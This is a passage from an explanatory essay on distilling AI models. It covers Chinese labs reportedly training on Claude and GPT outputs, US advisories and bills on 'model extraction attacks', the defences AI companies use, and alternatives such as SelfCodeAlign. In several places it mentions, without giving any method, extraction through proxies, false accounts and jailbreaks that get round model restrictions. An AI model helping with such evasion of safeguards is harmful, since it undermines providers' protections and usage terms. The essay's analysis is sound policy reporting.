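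### What Chinese researchers published themselves

The Reuters review is a different kind of evidence. Reuters read more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found researchers describing the practice openly:

- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
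- Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In 2026, the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents to help train a smaller model to do the coordinating.

These papers establish that people in China trained models on the outputs of American models, but they don't show that anyone used a false account to get those outputs. Training on another model's outputs is also common throughout this literature, and the dataset in the first example is smaller than most Wizard datasets. The university's researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on more advanced providers.

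### The American government's case

In September 2026, a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies assert that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "critical core" of their development.

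The advisory gives little evidence that a reader could check, and some of its details conflict. It lists models from which DeepSeek supposedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so it can't have been trained on outputs from either. Later updates to R1 and V3 might have been trained on outputs from some of the newer models, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period that the agencies give.

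Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published its weights under Apache 2.0, so Moonshot could run it on its own computers without an account. The advisory therefore groups together misuse of accounts and training that OpenAI's licence permits.

The agencies conclude from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. The scale shows that a company thought the outputs were worth collecting, but estimating how much they contributed to its models would require some idea of how good the models would have been without them.

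China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The spokesperson defended the practice in general but didn't answer the specific claims about false accounts.

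### Bills, memos and chip rules

Congress and the White House had begun to respond in April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks", publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. A day later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House science office released a memo accusing foreign entities of such attacks. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxies and jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

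It is hard to define what the bill should prohibit. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Under an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, training is a legitimate research method if it follows the terms or contracts set by a closed model's owner. This protects authorized work, but it also lets companies decide through their own terms which training is legitimate. If a government punishes people for breaking those terms, the terms have much more force than Henderson and Lemley think a court should give them.

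By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese company over distillation on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a response that relied more on technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open models. American officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to people Reuters interviewed, the Chinese side said it was open to acting if distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

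The strongest measure since then is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. It makes training harder whether or not the data came from an American model.

### Safeguards, free-riding and openness

Anthropic's main argument is that illicitly distilled models are likely to lack the original's safeguards, so they could spread help with weapons or cyberattacks. CNAS (2026) adds that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and others, and that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek. But a military could use a capable model in the same way even if it had learned nothing from Claude. Whether safeguards survive also depends partly on the training data, since student models trained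 on ChatGPT's ordinary replies picked up some of its caution.

Critics also accuse distillers of free-riding, because an AI company pays for years of research and a competitor gets much of the benefit for the price of some queries. Defenders of distillation reply that the AI companies built their models from other people's writing. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but not keep a library of pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in calling such training fair use and then forbidding others to do the same (quoted in SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"*, 2025).

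The two cases differ in that a customer of Anthropic has agreed to its terms, whereas most authors never had a contract with Anthropic that it could break. On the other hand, the customer at least pays for the answers. Someone who objects only to broken promises can consistently side with the AI companies, but someone who objects to using people's work without their consent has to object in both cases.

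Anthropic also says that distillation undermines export controls, because it lets Chinese labs close the gap by other means. It adds that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, which it considers another reason for controls. These claims are in some tension, because the more computing a lab saves by copying answers, the less chip limits hold it back. They are consistent only if distillation saves a lot of research but still leaves a lot of training to do.

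Defences against distillation also affect honest users. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Because distillers often exploited educational accounts and security research programmes, Anthropic has tightened checks on both. In October, it also began preventing users from editing conversation history, a change meant to protect Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. The three agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If the suspicion is wrong, a researcher unknowingly gets corrupted data.

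In a June 2026 post, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complained that the labs use "distillation", the name of a general training technique, for the specific problem of jailbreaking their services (Lambert, 2026). His essay *The Distillation Panic*, as summarized by bayesiansapien (2026), argues that this confusion was driving bills and oversight aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

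Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western lab may lawfully learn from a Chinese open model such as Moonshot's Kimi, but not from the outputs of GPT or Claude. If the accusations against Moonshot are true, some of what American companies learn from Kimi originally came from American models. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the question, but the point about licences doesn't depend on that.

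### How much rivals gain from it

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither side offered a measurement of its effect.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert describes current distillation as synthetic data. A developer collects a stronger model's outputs, usually through a paid service, and trains on them. The technique first called distillation, in 2015, trained a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, which gives much more information per word than the text alone.

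Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, gives a developer's view from Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. He considers such data mostly a "cold start" that prepares a model for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which he says produces the major gains. He says labs use model outputs instead of data from human experts because the outputs are far cheaper and nearly as good.

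The open experiments only partly support this. In WebExplorer, reinforcement learning doubled the score of a student that had first trained on a commercial model's searches. For WizardMath's Mistral student, however, training on GPT-4's solutions gave about five-sixths of the gain on GSM8K, and reinforcement learning gave the rest. That reinforcement learning also relied on GPT-4's labels. Anthropic likewise reports that the Chinese labs had Claude grade answers and generate tasks, so a stronger model may contribute to reinforcement learning even when the student isn't copying its replies.

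Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a lab catch up, not overtake, and that the practice matters for competition only if it helps labs with little computing power much more than those with a lot. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to such outputs would set labs back temporarily, and would most hurt independent labs that lack the data a company like ByteDance collects from its products.

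In remarks quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that abilities built on distillation may not hold up as detection improves. In November, Z.AI missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

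This is some of the most direct evidence that distillation matters to a leading Chinese lab, but it comes from one anonymous source, and the delay was short. Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, until the new chip rule threatened to push it into 2027. Meanwhile, it released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, which it says matches models around three or four times the size. Moonshot feared that losing overseas computing power, not access to Claude, could double the time between its major releases.

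### Training without a proprietary teacher

Researchers who want to avoid these restrictions can use human-written data, the student model's own outputs or a teacher model with an open licence. In 2023 these alternatives gave much worse performance, but the gap has since shrunk a great deal.

OctoPack, a 2023 project, built its training data from code and text written by people. Programmers who save a code change usually attach a short message, such as "fix off-by-one error in page count". The message can serve as an instruction, the old code as its input and the new code as the answer. The researchers collected 4 terabytes of such changes, filtered them heavily and added human-written conversations from Open Assistant. StarCoder trained on this data solved 46.2 percent of HumanEval, then the best result for a model that had not trained on OpenAI's outputs.

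WizardCoder started from the same base model and scored 57.3 percent, so avoiding ChatGPT lowered the score by about 11 points. Yet OctoPack's score almost equals the 45.7 percent that Luo and colleagues got by training on WizardCoder's unevolved seeds, which a language model had written. Human data worked about as well as the seeds, but not as well as the evolved problems with GPT-3.5's solutions.

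StarCoder2-Instruct, from April 2024, removed the outside teacher entirely. The method, later published as SelfCodeAlign, has four steps:

1. The base model reads snippets of good human-written code and lists the programming concepts in them.
2. It uses these concepts to write new tasks.
3. It writes several answers to each task, with tests for each answer.
4. A program runs the tests in isolation, and the model trains on answers that pass.

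The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2-Instruct scored 72.6 percent on HumanEval, slightly ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama-Instruct at 72.0. In the SelfCodeAlign paper, CodeQwen1.5-7B reached 67.1 percent on the stricter HumanEval+ after training on 74,000 examples it had generated itself. The same base model did worse when trained on answers distilled from GPT-4o or on OSS-Instruct or Evol-Instruct data from GPT-3.5.

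In this comparison, then, giving up the proprietary teacher did not reduce performance on code. The tests probably explain much of that, since WizardCoder's pipeline never ran the code in its training answers. The student also learned from text it was likely to write anyway, which fits the evidence that a good teacher has to suit its student. The method needs a base model that can already solve a fair number of the tasks, and it is harder to apply to essays or advice, where no program can check the answer. CodeQwen's developers haven't published its pretraining data, so the model may have been trained on plenty of ChatGPT's text before it was trained on its own outputs.

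Developers can use open-weight models as teachers for the other subjects. In 2023, replacing ChatGPT with Llama 2 as the teacher lowered WizardLM's average score by 2.7 points, but by 2024, models trained on the outputs of the small Gemma-2-9B were better at chat than those trained on GPT-4's. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models remove the need to use Claude or GPT, and may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them.

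Some open-weight models have licences that restrict how developers can use their outputs. Llama 2's licence prohibited using its outputs to improve any language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives, so a developer could not have used them to train a Mistral model. Meta relaxed this with Llama 3.1, whose licence allows such use if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Gemma 2's terms also apply to models trained on its outputs to perform similarly. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the equally permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

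An open licence from DeepSeek can't waive anyone else's rights. If the US agencies are right that R1 was trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a dataset of R1's answers is partly and indirectly derived from those models. But a developer who trains on that dataset has made no agreement with OpenAI, and is in much the same legal position as someone who downloaded WizardLM's data in 2023.
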